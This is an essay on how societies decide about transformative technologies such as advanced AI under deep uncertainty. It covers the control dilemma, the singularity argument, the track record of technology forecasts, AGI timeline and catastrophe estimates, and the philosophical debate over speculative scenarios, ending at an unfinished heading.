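# Deciding about transformative technologies under deep uncertainty

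## The decision and what makes it hard

When a powerful new technology appears, a society has to decide whether to fund it, leave it alone, slow it down or forbid it, usually before anyone can reliably predict what it will do. Economists, philosophers, lawyers and policy analysts have worked on this problem. The decision is hardest when some of the imagined outcomes are enormous. The standard example is the singularity, a hypothetical period in which technological change, usually driven by self-improving artificial intelligence (AI), becomes too fast for people to foresee or control.

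The usual way to inform public decisions about such technologies is technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects on society. The practice began in the United States in the 1960s, with work on supersonic aircraft, pollution and genetic screening. Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and closed it in 1995 by ending its funding. Several European parliaments have comparable offices, including those of France, Britain and Germany, and a panel called STOA advises the European Parliament. Some of these bodies rely mainly on experts, while others, such as the Danish Board of Technology, have also consulted panels of lay citizens.

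*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the past forty years of risk management, concludes that formal assessments have rarely guided collective decisions in advance, and have instead drifted towards easier questions or become mere procedure. It attributes this to a mismatch between benefits and harms. An innovation's benefits tend to be concrete and immediate, and go to people who know they are getting them, while its harms tend to be diffuse, delayed and unexpected, and fall on everyone. Regulators therefore spend much of their time trying to catch up with technologies that already have customers and defenders.

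### The control dilemma

David Collingridge gave the best-known account of this predicament in his 1980 book on the social control of technology. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

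Early on, little is known about a technology's effects because many of them depend on how people use it, and people have not used it yet. An engineer with complete knowledge of the first motor cars could not have predicted suburbs or smog from the drawings. Changing the technology becomes harder later because people invest in factories, learn trades, write laws and choose where to live on the assumption that it will stay, which gives them a reason to resist change.

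Collingridge still saw ways to control technology. His remedies centre on corrigibility, the ease with which people can discover that a decision was mistaken and correct it. A society can keep several technical options alive so that it depends on none of them, prefer many small installations to a few huge ones, and choose designs that tolerate error. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his analysis.

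Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is real but less severe than its strongest version. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes some kinds of case in which control has worked. In one, the technology is new but its dangers are familiar. A new engine, for example, emits pollutants whose effects chemists already know. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before acting, but they eventually made manufacturers clean them up. In another, which includes civil aviation and nuclear power, rare accidents have complicated causes that analysts cannot fully work out beforehand. Strong control can compensate for this limited knowledge because the operators are few and competent, and engineers can build in several layers of protection.

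According to the same article, control is hardest when the mechanism of harm is new, when the harm depends on how people and governments react, or when the technology is a broad, loosely defined capability with no fixed use. AI arguably has all three features. Despite the record of success, catching up later is good enough only if the damage done in the meantime can still be repaired.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

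A roulette player knows every possible result and its probability. Economists call this risk. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, a word he reserved for unknowns that numerical probabilities describe poorly.

A thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 shows why the difference matters. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, as if black had less than a one-in-three chance. The same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which makes sense only if black has more than a one-in-three chance. No single probability for black fits both preferences. These people choose the bet with known odds each time, and a theory that assigns a single probability to every unknown cannot account for that motive.

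Even the urn is a tame case, because everyone agrees on what is in it and on what a win is worth. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of long-term policy from the RAND Corporation, gave a definition for situations that lack this common ground. Uncertainty is deep, on their definition, when the experts have no reliable knowledge of at least one of these things, or when the people who must decide cannot agree about it:

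- the models that describe how the parts of a system interact, and so how actions lead to outcomes;
- the probabilities of the important unknowns in those models;
- the value of the different outcomes.

They took the phrase from a 2001 talk by the economist Kenneth Arrow on the position of climate policymakers, and supplied the definition themselves.

Because deep uncertainty includes cases where people "cannot agree", a society can be deeply uncertain even when two groups of experts are each quite sure of their own model. More confidence on either side would not help the society choose between them. Lempert and colleagues point out that a conventional analysis requires agreed assumptions at the outset, so it can end in gridlock before it compares any policies. If the participants do settle on a best estimate, the policy that suits it may fail badly when something else happens.

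Disagreement about the value of outcomes is easy to overlook. Suppose everyone agreed that a technology would end most paid work and make most people materially rich. Some would call this a liberation, and others a loss that no income could make up for. Further research into the technology might never settle this disagreement.

### Change that nobody can take back

A transformative technology changes society broadly and in practice irreversibly. Many other technologies are uncertain too, but they don't raise a question for the whole of society. If a new kind of kitchen appliance disappoints, people stop buying it. The idea of irreversibility in this definition comes from Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019). *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* examines what the great changes in the history of technology had in common, and identifies "practically irreversible change"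 in the course of human life and progress. A change is practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it, given the will, knowledge and resources of the time.

A transformative technology can be hard to reverse for two reasons. People can come to depend on it, as they do on electricity. Abolishing electricity now would disrupt hospitals and trade and very probably kill a catastrophic number of people. A technology can also permanently change incentives. Even if states dismantled every nuclear weapon, the knowledge of how to build one would remain, so the calculations of rival powers would never return to what they were before 1945.

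Irreversibility alone does not make a technology transformative. The QWERTY keyboard has outlived the typewriter it was designed for, yet nobody would say that it changed civilisation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore add two dimensions, breadth and extremity, and distinguish three levels. Narrowly transformative technologies change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative technologies change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative change is large enough to alter long-run measures of human welfare, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. They find no clear evidence that any single technology has ever done this alone; clusters of technologies did it, together with other social changes.

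Under this definition, irreversible change can be good, and few people would want to give up electricity. But irreversibility rules out the easy way to deal with ignorance, which is to try something and stop if it goes wrong. Regulators could correct the mistake of the dirty cars over decades. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also leave open whether milder changes would come first and give warning of radical change. If not, a society that waits for a warning may never get one it can use.

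### The singularity

Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958 that the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken to him of an approaching "singularity" in history. The novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized the word. The central argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. The argument is short, and its steps are of very different kinds.

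1. People build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. This is an empirical claim about what engineers can achieve.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. This is close to true by definition.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can. Since people designed the first one, it can design something better than itself. This follows from the steps above, provided that there is still room for improvement.
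4. The new machine stands in the same position, and so does its successor, and the improvements do not dwindle. This is an empirical claim, and the most disputed one.
5. The gains accumulate, within a fairly short time, into intelligence far beyond the human level. This too is an empirical claim, about totals and about speed.

In recursive self-improvement, AI does research that produces more capable AI, which then does the research better. I. J. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

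In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) restated the argument for a singularity with explicit premises so that opponents could see exactly which ones to dispute. He argues that machines will reach human-level intelligence because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and because the brain appears to be a machine that people could in principle emulate. The conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", meaning anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to build others, such as a war or a deliberate decision to prevent the research. The argument therefore does not prove that the singularity is inevitable, and a society could still choose to prevent it.

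The argument for an intelligence explosion depends mostly on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good's reasoning gives a reason to expect each machine to be better than the last, but not to expect the improvements to stay as large. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, 49 generations multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold. In an example that Chalmers considers, a gain of 10 percent leads instead to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Intelligence then never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting point, so there is no explosion even though every machine improves on its maker.

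Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and that the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Physical limits would stop the process well before speed became infinite. Chalmers notes that such an explosion of speed and an explosion of intelligence could each happen without the other, though they would reinforce each other.

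The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the growth assumptions are far too strong. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come near the human level, but he disputes the rapid growth that is supposed to follow. In one model from Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Curves of this shape have fitted real data for limited periods before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population and projected an infinite number of people by 2026.

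Thorstad's more specific reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. From 1971 to 2014, computer chips doubled in capacity about every two years, but the industry's research productivity fell eighteen-fold, and firms compensated with vast amounts of money and labour.

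The chip figures can support either side, because they show both that each doubling became harder and that enough growth in effort kept the doubling going for four decades. Recursive self-improvement would increase the effort, since better AI amounts to more and better researchers. *Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson and a co-author, develops this argument in reply to recent sceptics and includes a mathematical model of the conditions for strong growth. One critic objected that a laboratory staffed by a thousand copies of the same excellent scientist would share all of that scientist's blind spots. The reply was that ordinary hiring is also limited, because each new recruit comes from a shrinking pool of talent. Reflection alone cannot settle how much a copy of a researcher is worth, but measurements from AI laboratories have begun to provide evidence.

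*Rebooting the Singularity* also separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. This seems right for public decisions. If a legislature needs three years to pass a law, it doesn't matter whether growth goes to infinity or only transforms the technology in two years. Either way, there would be little or no time between Collingridge's two moments, when it is too early to know and when it is too late to act.

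### Two errors, and the decision to postpone

A society can err by restricting a technology that would have been good, or by permitting one that turns out to be disastrous. Measures that make one error less likely tend to make the other more likely, unless they also improve what people know.

The harm from excessive restriction is hard to see because it consists of things that never happened. Nuclear power gives an idea of its size. The 1986 Chernobyl accident soon killed roughly 35 people, and projections put later cancer deaths at about 4,000. Pollution from coal-fired power stations in the United States killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*. A country that refuses reactors and burns coal instead may be choosing the deadlier option, and no one will trace a particular death to the refusal. I. J. Good would have seen similar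 harm in holding back the singularity, since the abstract of his 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine.

Pressure from people who stand to profit can lead a society to permit too much. When nobody knows how many fish a fishery can sustain, the people who profit from fishing press for optimistic estimates and often get them. With a transformative technology, permitting too much may also be irreversible. A society that wrongly refuses a technology can usually change its mind later, although the people who would have benefited in the meantime will have lost their chance.

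A government that could err in either direction may prefer to postpone the decision until more is known, but postponing is itself a choice to keep the existing rule in the meantime. If developers may proceed unless someone forbids it, they continue working during a year's delay, and by the end of it the technology has more investors, users and employees who will resist a restriction. If developers need a licence first, the delay prolongs a prohibition, and people who would have benefited from the technology go without it. Postponement may still be wise, but that depends on what the society learns in the interval and what it can no longer undo at the end.

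### A running example

A small example with invented payoffs lets us compare decision methods on the same problem. A society can develop a new technology at full speed (Proceed), develop it under a speed limit (Pace), or not develop it (Stop). The technology will turn out in one of three ways, and nobody can tell beforehand which.

| | Ordinary | Great benefit | Catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
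| **Proceed** | 10 | 400 | −1000 |
| **Pace** | 7 | 300 | −300 |
| **Stop** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each number is the total value to society of choosing that option if the technology turns out that way, counting lives, health and freedom as well as money. The unit is arbitrary. Stop is the baseline, so every other number measures how much better or worse things go than they would without the technology.

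In the "ordinary" column, the technology is one more useful product. Full-speed development yields 10, and development under a speed limit yields 7 because some of the benefit arrives late or not at all. In the "great benefit" column, the technology does what its advocates hope, on the scale of curing major diseases or ending poverty. Full speed yields 400, and the speed limit reduces that to 300. The lost 100 includes the deaths of people whom an earlier cure would have saved.

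In the "catastrophe" column, full-speed development leads to a loss of 1000, two and a half times the greatest gain in the table. The loss under the speed limit is 300, because the example assumes that slower development gives people time to notice trouble and contain much of the damage, but not all of it. A critic who thinks a speed limit would achieve nothing should change −300 to −1000, and one who thinks it would give ample warning should change it to something close to zero.

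The zeros in the bottom row mean that life goes on as it would have without the technology. A society that stops the technology gets 0 even if the technology would have been a great benefit. In that case, it gives up the benefit and will probably never find out what it missed.

Proceeding has the highest payoff in two of the columns and stopping has the highest in the third, so the table alone does not settle the choice. It omits the probabilities of the three columns because, under deep uncertainty, the parties do not agree on any, and they may well dispute the payoffs too. The table also favours stopping by assuming that a decision to stop keeps the technology out of the world. If a rival country or company develops it anyway, the zeros in the Stop row are wrong.

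## How far the effects of a technology can be foreseen

The table of Proceed, Pace and Stop has no probabilities, and adding them would require a forecast. Reliable forecasts would also remove the control dilemma, because a society that knew a technology's harms in advance could act while the technology was still easy to change. Researchers have checked large sets of old predictions to see how many came true, and their results give some idea of how reliable new forecasts are likely to be.

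### How forecasters work

Trend extrapolation extends the curve of a quantity that has been measured for years. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, at which AI systems fail half the time. This "time horizon" doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, going from one-hour tasks to forty-hour tasks takes a little over five doublings, or about three years. With a doubling time of four months, it would take less than two years. Because extrapolation doesn't depend on a theory of why the curve rises, it can't be used to predict when the trend will change.

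In an expert survey, researchers ask many specialists for a date or a probability and usually report the median answer. Specialists know things that no data series contains, but people who are optimistic about a field are more likely to work in it. Scenario writers describe several possible futures in detail, often without claiming that any is likely, so that planners can work out how they would respond. Scenarios are hard to score because they can be useful even if they never happen.

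Structured forecasting starts with a question that will have a definite answer by a definite date. Forecasters give numerical probabilities, and the organisers score them. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it 80 percent scores 0.04, and one who gave it 50 percent scores 0.25. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a working paper from the Forecasting Research Institute. Their advantage persisted over several years of questions about geopolitics.

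### The record of past forecasts

The classic study of predictions about a single technology is *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool. It compares what people expected of the telephone from 1876 to the Second World War with what happened. Some forecast well and others badly. Journalists and reformers, for example, wrongly predicted that the telephone would defeat crime, but telephone engineers and the police did not. According to Book and Frontani's summary of Pool's finding in *Forecasting the Internet* (2002), the best forecasters considered the technology and its market together, asking both what engineers could build and what customers would pay for. Most of the predictions Pool collected contained little analysis of the market.

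Book and Frontani used Pool's method to classify 244 predictions about the internet from 1993 to 1995. Many of the hopes in these predictions were old. People had expected the telephone to strengthen democracy, let workers move out of the cities and change how wars are fought. Elon University, which keeps an archive of such predictions, notes that people later expected nearly the same of the internet. Some of these predictions came true. But when people make the same predictions about two different technologies, they are probably drawing more on general hopes about communication than on an analysis of either one.

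Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from that period with the outcomes and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to it. Specialists in the relevant field did no better than anyone else. Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technologies, which are the main subject of technology assessment, significantly less accurately than the technologies themselves.

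In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they expected by the end of the century. Albright later asked eight experts to grade each forecast on a five-point scale from a remarkable success to a baffling mistake. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, a forecast counted as accurate if its average grade fell in the top two categories. Fewer than half of the forecasts met this standard. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* reports that about 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with 50 percent or less in every other field. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, but they could not explain why. This is mildly encouraging for AI,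 although it is easier to foresee that computers will become fast and cheap than to foresee what people will do with them.

The most detailed study is by Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*. It covers forecasts made at least ten years ahead, in 16 documents that governments, industry bodies and research institutes published between 1964 and 2000. Mullins and her team could check 435 of them. They allowed an error of 30 percent of the forecast's length, so an event forecast ten years ahead could arrive three years early or three years late. About 35 percent of the forecasts succeeded, and the methods differed considerably:

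| Method | Forecasts checked | Successful |
|---|---:|---:|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

By Mullins's calculation, a random guess would have succeeded 21 percent of the time. The low success rate for experts is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of their forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study. Mullins also concludes that every method beats guessing, but her tests could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing, and failing to show that is not evidence that it is better. Trend forecasts succeeded well over 21 percent of the time, but the evidence that experts beat guessing is poor.

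She also found that forecasts of more than twenty years succeeded about as often as ten-year forecasts, though the rule also allowed them larger errors in timing. Events came earlier than forecast about as often as they came later, so there is no simple correction, such as adding a decade to every date. Fye and colleagues found the same balance between early and late events. In their sample, experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

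Well-known forecasters have a mixed record at best. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, checked the "breakthrough technologies" picked by MIT's *Technology Review* and found only four with sales above $10 billion. In *Futurist predictions*, the blogger Dan Luu graded Ray Kurzweil, who helped to popularise the singularity, as 7 percent accurate. Luu attributed the errors partly to Kurzweil's assumption that exponential progress must continue. This is one person's grading, and a more lenient reader of vague predictions would get a higher number.

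### When artificial general intelligence might arrive

Most forecasts of advanced AI concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The forecast dates have become much earlier in a few years. Sarma and colleagues compare several kinds of forecast in an April 2026 review, which language models largely drafted under human direction and checking. The median date for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2060 in a 2022 survey of AI researchers and 2047 in the 2023 survey. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A 2020 model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated when computing power would match that of the brain, gave a median of about 2050. Analysts who later put in newer trend data got about 2030.

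Sarma and colleagues consider the direction of this movement a more robust signal than any particular year. They add that optimists and pessimists have converged, but they don't quantify this, and the remaining range is still wide. Nearly all the forecasters tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) moved their dates later during 2025, but all those who revised their forecasts between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its dates slightly earlier again in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

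The dates depend heavily on the question. In the 2023 survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, which is 69 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence. Part of this gap is reasonable, since employers may take years to adopt machines that already work. But Sarma and colleagues report that rewording the same definition can also shift the answer by ten to fifteen years, which suggests that researchers do not know the date.

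Sarma and colleagues find several gaps in the methods for predicting AGI. The most basic is that nobody can have a track record of predicting it, because it has happened at most once. An earlier analysis of 95 predictions about AI found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters who score well on short-term, well-defined questions may do much worse on a distant and vague one.

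The measurements behind the forecasts have problems too. Developers train their systems to do well on public tests, and the test questions can leak into the training data. When researchers hid one of the answer options in a widely used multiple-choice test, GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57 percent of the time, which raised the suspicion that the test was in its training data. OpenAI paid for a mathematics benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who had written problems for it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its model's score. The models that turn such data into predicted dates were mostly built by single teams, and outside researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce them. Forecasts can also change what they predict. The semiconductor industry used Moore's law, the two-year doubling of chip capacity, as a shared plan, which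 helped make it true.

The most useful recent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports answers from April and May 2026. Its demanding definition of AGI requires a commercial system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance of a date before 2039 and a 25 percent chance of one after 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a chance of roughly 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050.

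The question is about what the panel will agree on, which is a little different from what will be true. The Forecasting Research Institute has misreported a question of this type before. Readers of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's post that launched the panel, noticed the error, and the institute corrected it.

Some laboratory leaders expect much earlier dates. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates across several fields within one to two years, or by early 2028. Some of the difference comes from definitions. A system could do brilliant work in several sciences inside the company that built it and still fail the panel's test, which covers every office job and limits cost. Laboratory leaders also see unreleased systems, and they have a commercial interest in being believed. Sarma and colleagues point out that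 the firms with the boldest forecasts often invest the most, so their spending does not independently confirm their dates.

Recent evidence on near-term questions suggests that the panel may be underestimating the pace of progress. In the same survey, the median expert expected the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, at a stricter standard of 80 percent success. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, less than twenty minutes short of that forecast with more than seven months left in the year.

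### Estimates of catastrophe

Estimates of how badly AI could go vary even more than the dates. In 2022 Ezra Karger and colleagues ran a tournament, with results published in 2023, in which superforecasters and specialists spent months exchanging arguments about threats to humanity. There were prizes for persuasive arguments, but the exchange did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. The median superforecaster gave a 2.1 percent chance that by 2100 AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, while the median AI specialist gave 12 percent. For human extinction from AI, the figures were 0.4 and 3 percent.

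In the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run effects of advanced AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10 percent chance. These figures predate several generations of AI systems. They also cannot be averaged with the tournament's, because the tournament defined its outcomes by the number of deaths by 2100, while the survey set no deadline and let respondents partly decide what counted as "extremely bad".

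### Whether such numbers should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They considered the ways someone could justify such an estimate and concluded that none of them works for this risk.

An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from data on millions of similar drivers. Statisticians call such a group a reference class, and AI catastrophe has none, because no past event is similar enough. An astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from well-tested physics, but nobody has a tested theory of how advanced AI would behave or how societies would respond. Forecasts of AI catastrophe therefore depend on the forecaster's judgement. A good record is a reason to trust that judgement, but a record on ordinary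 questions is weak evidence of accuracy about rare disasters.

This follows from the scoring rule. If a disaster does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a 2 percent chance gets a Brier score of 0.0004, and one who gave it 0.2 percent gets 0.000004. Although the estimates differ tenfold, the difference in scores is too small to notice once they are averaged with scores on other questions. Larger disagreements would show up given enough cases. If ten independent threats each have a 30 percent chance of happening, the chance that none happens is about 3 percent, whereas at 2 percent each it is about 82 percent. Ten such cases would therefore provide strong evidence about which forecaster was right. AI catastrophe cannot be tested this way, because there are not ten cases to compare and the first catastrophe might leave no one alive to score the forecasts.

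Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, such as those that increase resilience.

The usual reply is that a government cannot avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. Suppose it ranks options by expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In the running example, Proceed is better than Pace by at most 100 without a catastrophe and worse by 700 with one. Even on the most favourable assumption about the benefits, Proceed can therefore rank higher only if the chance of catastrophe is below 12.5 percent. Stop is better than Pace by 300 in a catastrophe and worse by at least 7 otherwise, so it can rank higher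 only if that chance is above about 2.3 percent. A government that chose Proceed or Stop without stating a probability would still be acting as if the chance fell within the corresponding range.

This reply applies only to governments that rank options by expected value, and there are rules for choosing that need no single probability. Narayanan and Kapoor could also accept that every choice implies a probability but deny that this probability justifies the choice to the people it affects. But then a state that lets a company develop a dangerous technology must justify that choice too, because it exposes the public to a risk based on a low estimate that reasonable people can also reject.

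The objection seems right about precise figures. Nobody could show that the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent rather than 10, so a policy that depends on the difference is poorly supported. But the objection gives no reason to treat the chance as zero, because an estimate of zero has no better reference class than an estimate of 10 percent.

### A range and signs to watch

Decision-makers can use a range of probabilities without claiming to know where in it the true value lies. The running example assumes that the chance of catastrophe is somewhere between 2 and 30 percent. The lower end is close to the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament. The upper end is a round number, high enough to include the estimates of many of the researchers who are much more worried than the median. Both thresholds above, 2.3 and 12.5 percent, fall inside this range, so decision-makers cannot choose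 between the three options from the range alone.

Decision-makers can also use forecasts to work out what to look for. Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which observations would call for a new assessment. Their examples are AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. Either would be hard to reconcile with the view that transformative AI is decades away. They advise against letting such signs trigger a policy automatically, because AI has passed several thresholds that once looked remarkable, and experts still disagreed about what each one meant.

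In a METR experiment with AI tools from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with the tools than without them, yet believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the result is a reason not to rely on users' reports. Measurements of how much AI speeds up research would be more informative, but most of the data they require, such as internal records of who or what wrote the code, belongs to the AI laboratories. A government that wants to detect such a speedup in time has to arrange access to the data before it needs it.

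## Which speculative scenarios deserve weight

Before anyone estimates the probability of a catastrophe, someone has to decide to give it a column in the table. People can imagine far more outcomes than a table can hold, and each one included can change the decision. In the running example, two of the three columns, "great benefit" and "catastrophe", describe things that have never happened. Philosophers disagree about whether such scenarios belong in public decisions. Much of their debate took place in the 2000s and concerned nanotechnology (engineering materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules), but most of the arguments apply equally to AI.

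### How an "if" becomes a "then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) criticized a pattern in writing about the ethics of future technologies. A writer begins a sentence with a technology that might one day be possible and ends it with a consequence that people must deal with now, treating the "if" as settled.

One of Nordmann's examples is research on ageing. If people could ever stop ageing altogether, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. This is true, and people can accept it without having an opinion about the research. Nordmann warns against dropping the "if" and treating anyone who doubts that the research will succeed as already complicit in murder. That would create a duty to support the research, however remote its chances.

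Trend curves often lead people to forget that a scenario is conditional. According to the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, these devices could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later, and might match the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from spelling out letters by concentrating hard to communicating thoughts as if by speech, since nobody had established that a thought is something a device could find in a brain. He also complained that enthusiasts confuse what the laws of nature permit with what people can build.

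Nordmann calls ethical concern a scarce resource. Ethicists, journalists and legislators have limited time, so attention to one subject leaves less for others. While some of them debated implants that would read minds, surgeons were already treating tremors and severe depression with deep-brain stimulation, in which electrodes act directly on the brain. The treatment can alter a patient's mood at the flick of a switch, and Nordmann thought it deserved the attention more.

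He accepts some claims about the future. With global warming, he writes, the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, without assuming any scientific breakthrough. They then looked for ways to slow it rather than calling for an ethics of life under water. He also suggests that we can recognise a reasonable extrapolation, without judging how likely it is, by checking whether people use it to justify research that already has funding. Advanced AI easily passes this test today.

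In 2007, however, AI was one of Nordmann's targets. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well be false, so people should consider the possibility of such machines within 50 years. Nordmann objected that Bostrom was treating a lack of proof that something is impossible as a sufficient reason to take it seriously. The objection is sound, because the same reasoning would also justify taking immortality seriously. But a scenario can deserve attention even if its early advocates argue for it badly, and human-level AI turned out to be such a scenario. The expert forecasts in the previous section imply a chance of roughly 40 percent that even a demanding version of it will exist by 2050.

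In later work, Nordmann described a difficulty he called "plausibility squared", in which people assessing a scenario judge what would be plausible in an imagined world that is itself only plausible. Suppose a story about AI has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones do. Each step sounds likely, but the whole story has only about a 33 percent chance of happening. If three independent stories of this kind end in the same outcome, however, the chance of that outcome is about 70 percent. A long chain of steps is therefore a good reason to doubt a particular story, but a weaker reason to doubt an outcome that could come about in several ways.

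### The case for speculating

In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that if ethicists refused to discuss speculative scenarios, scientific progress would have no ethical guidance and some of the most important projects in ethics would have to stop. In a passage that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson quotes in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), she adds that some very unlikely events would be so bad that preparing for them brings the best net benefits. Her example was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would destroy the Earth. Hansson answers that physicists could dispel this fear because particles from space constantly strike the planet with at least as much energy. But somebody had to take the fear seriously enough to check it, which supports Roache's position.

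The control dilemma also supports her. Instead of speculating, ethicists could wait to join the debate until a definite problem appears, as they did when scientists began to ask whether nanoparticles were toxic. Waiting works if people can still repair the damage and change the technology at that point, but with a transformative technology they may not be able to.

Roache's own standard is hard to apply, however. To work out which preparations bring the best net benefits, a government needs probabilities and values for the outcomes, and under deep uncertainty the parties do not agree on those probabilities and values.

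Some of the disagreement disappears if people separate using a scenario to anticipate the future from using it to examine the present. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, defend speculation partly as a way to see present problems more clearly. Existing artificial placentas cannot replace pregnancy, but writers who imagine one that could, in today's hospitals, have shown how doctors who already see a pregnant woman and her fetus as opponents might use it to coerce her. This criticism of present care holds even if nobody ever perfects the device. Johnson and Romanis ask writers to be clear about where the value of their speculative work comes from and not to assume that a technology is bound to arrive.

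Nordmann does not object to this use. He notes that philosophers take their thought experiments seriously enough to learn from them without believing them. But a government that restricts research because of a scenario needs some reason to think the scenario could happen, because the restriction has downsides whether or not the scenario is realistic.

People can also study the future without trying to know it. Urueña (2022) argues in *Responsibility through Anticipation?* that Nordmann's objections assume anticipation means using knowledge about what may come to prepare for it. Urueña distinguishes this from approaches that plan for a future, explore several futures or critically examine the visions that other people promote. He thinks Nordmann's criticisms strengthen the case for the critical approach.

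### Taking a vision apart

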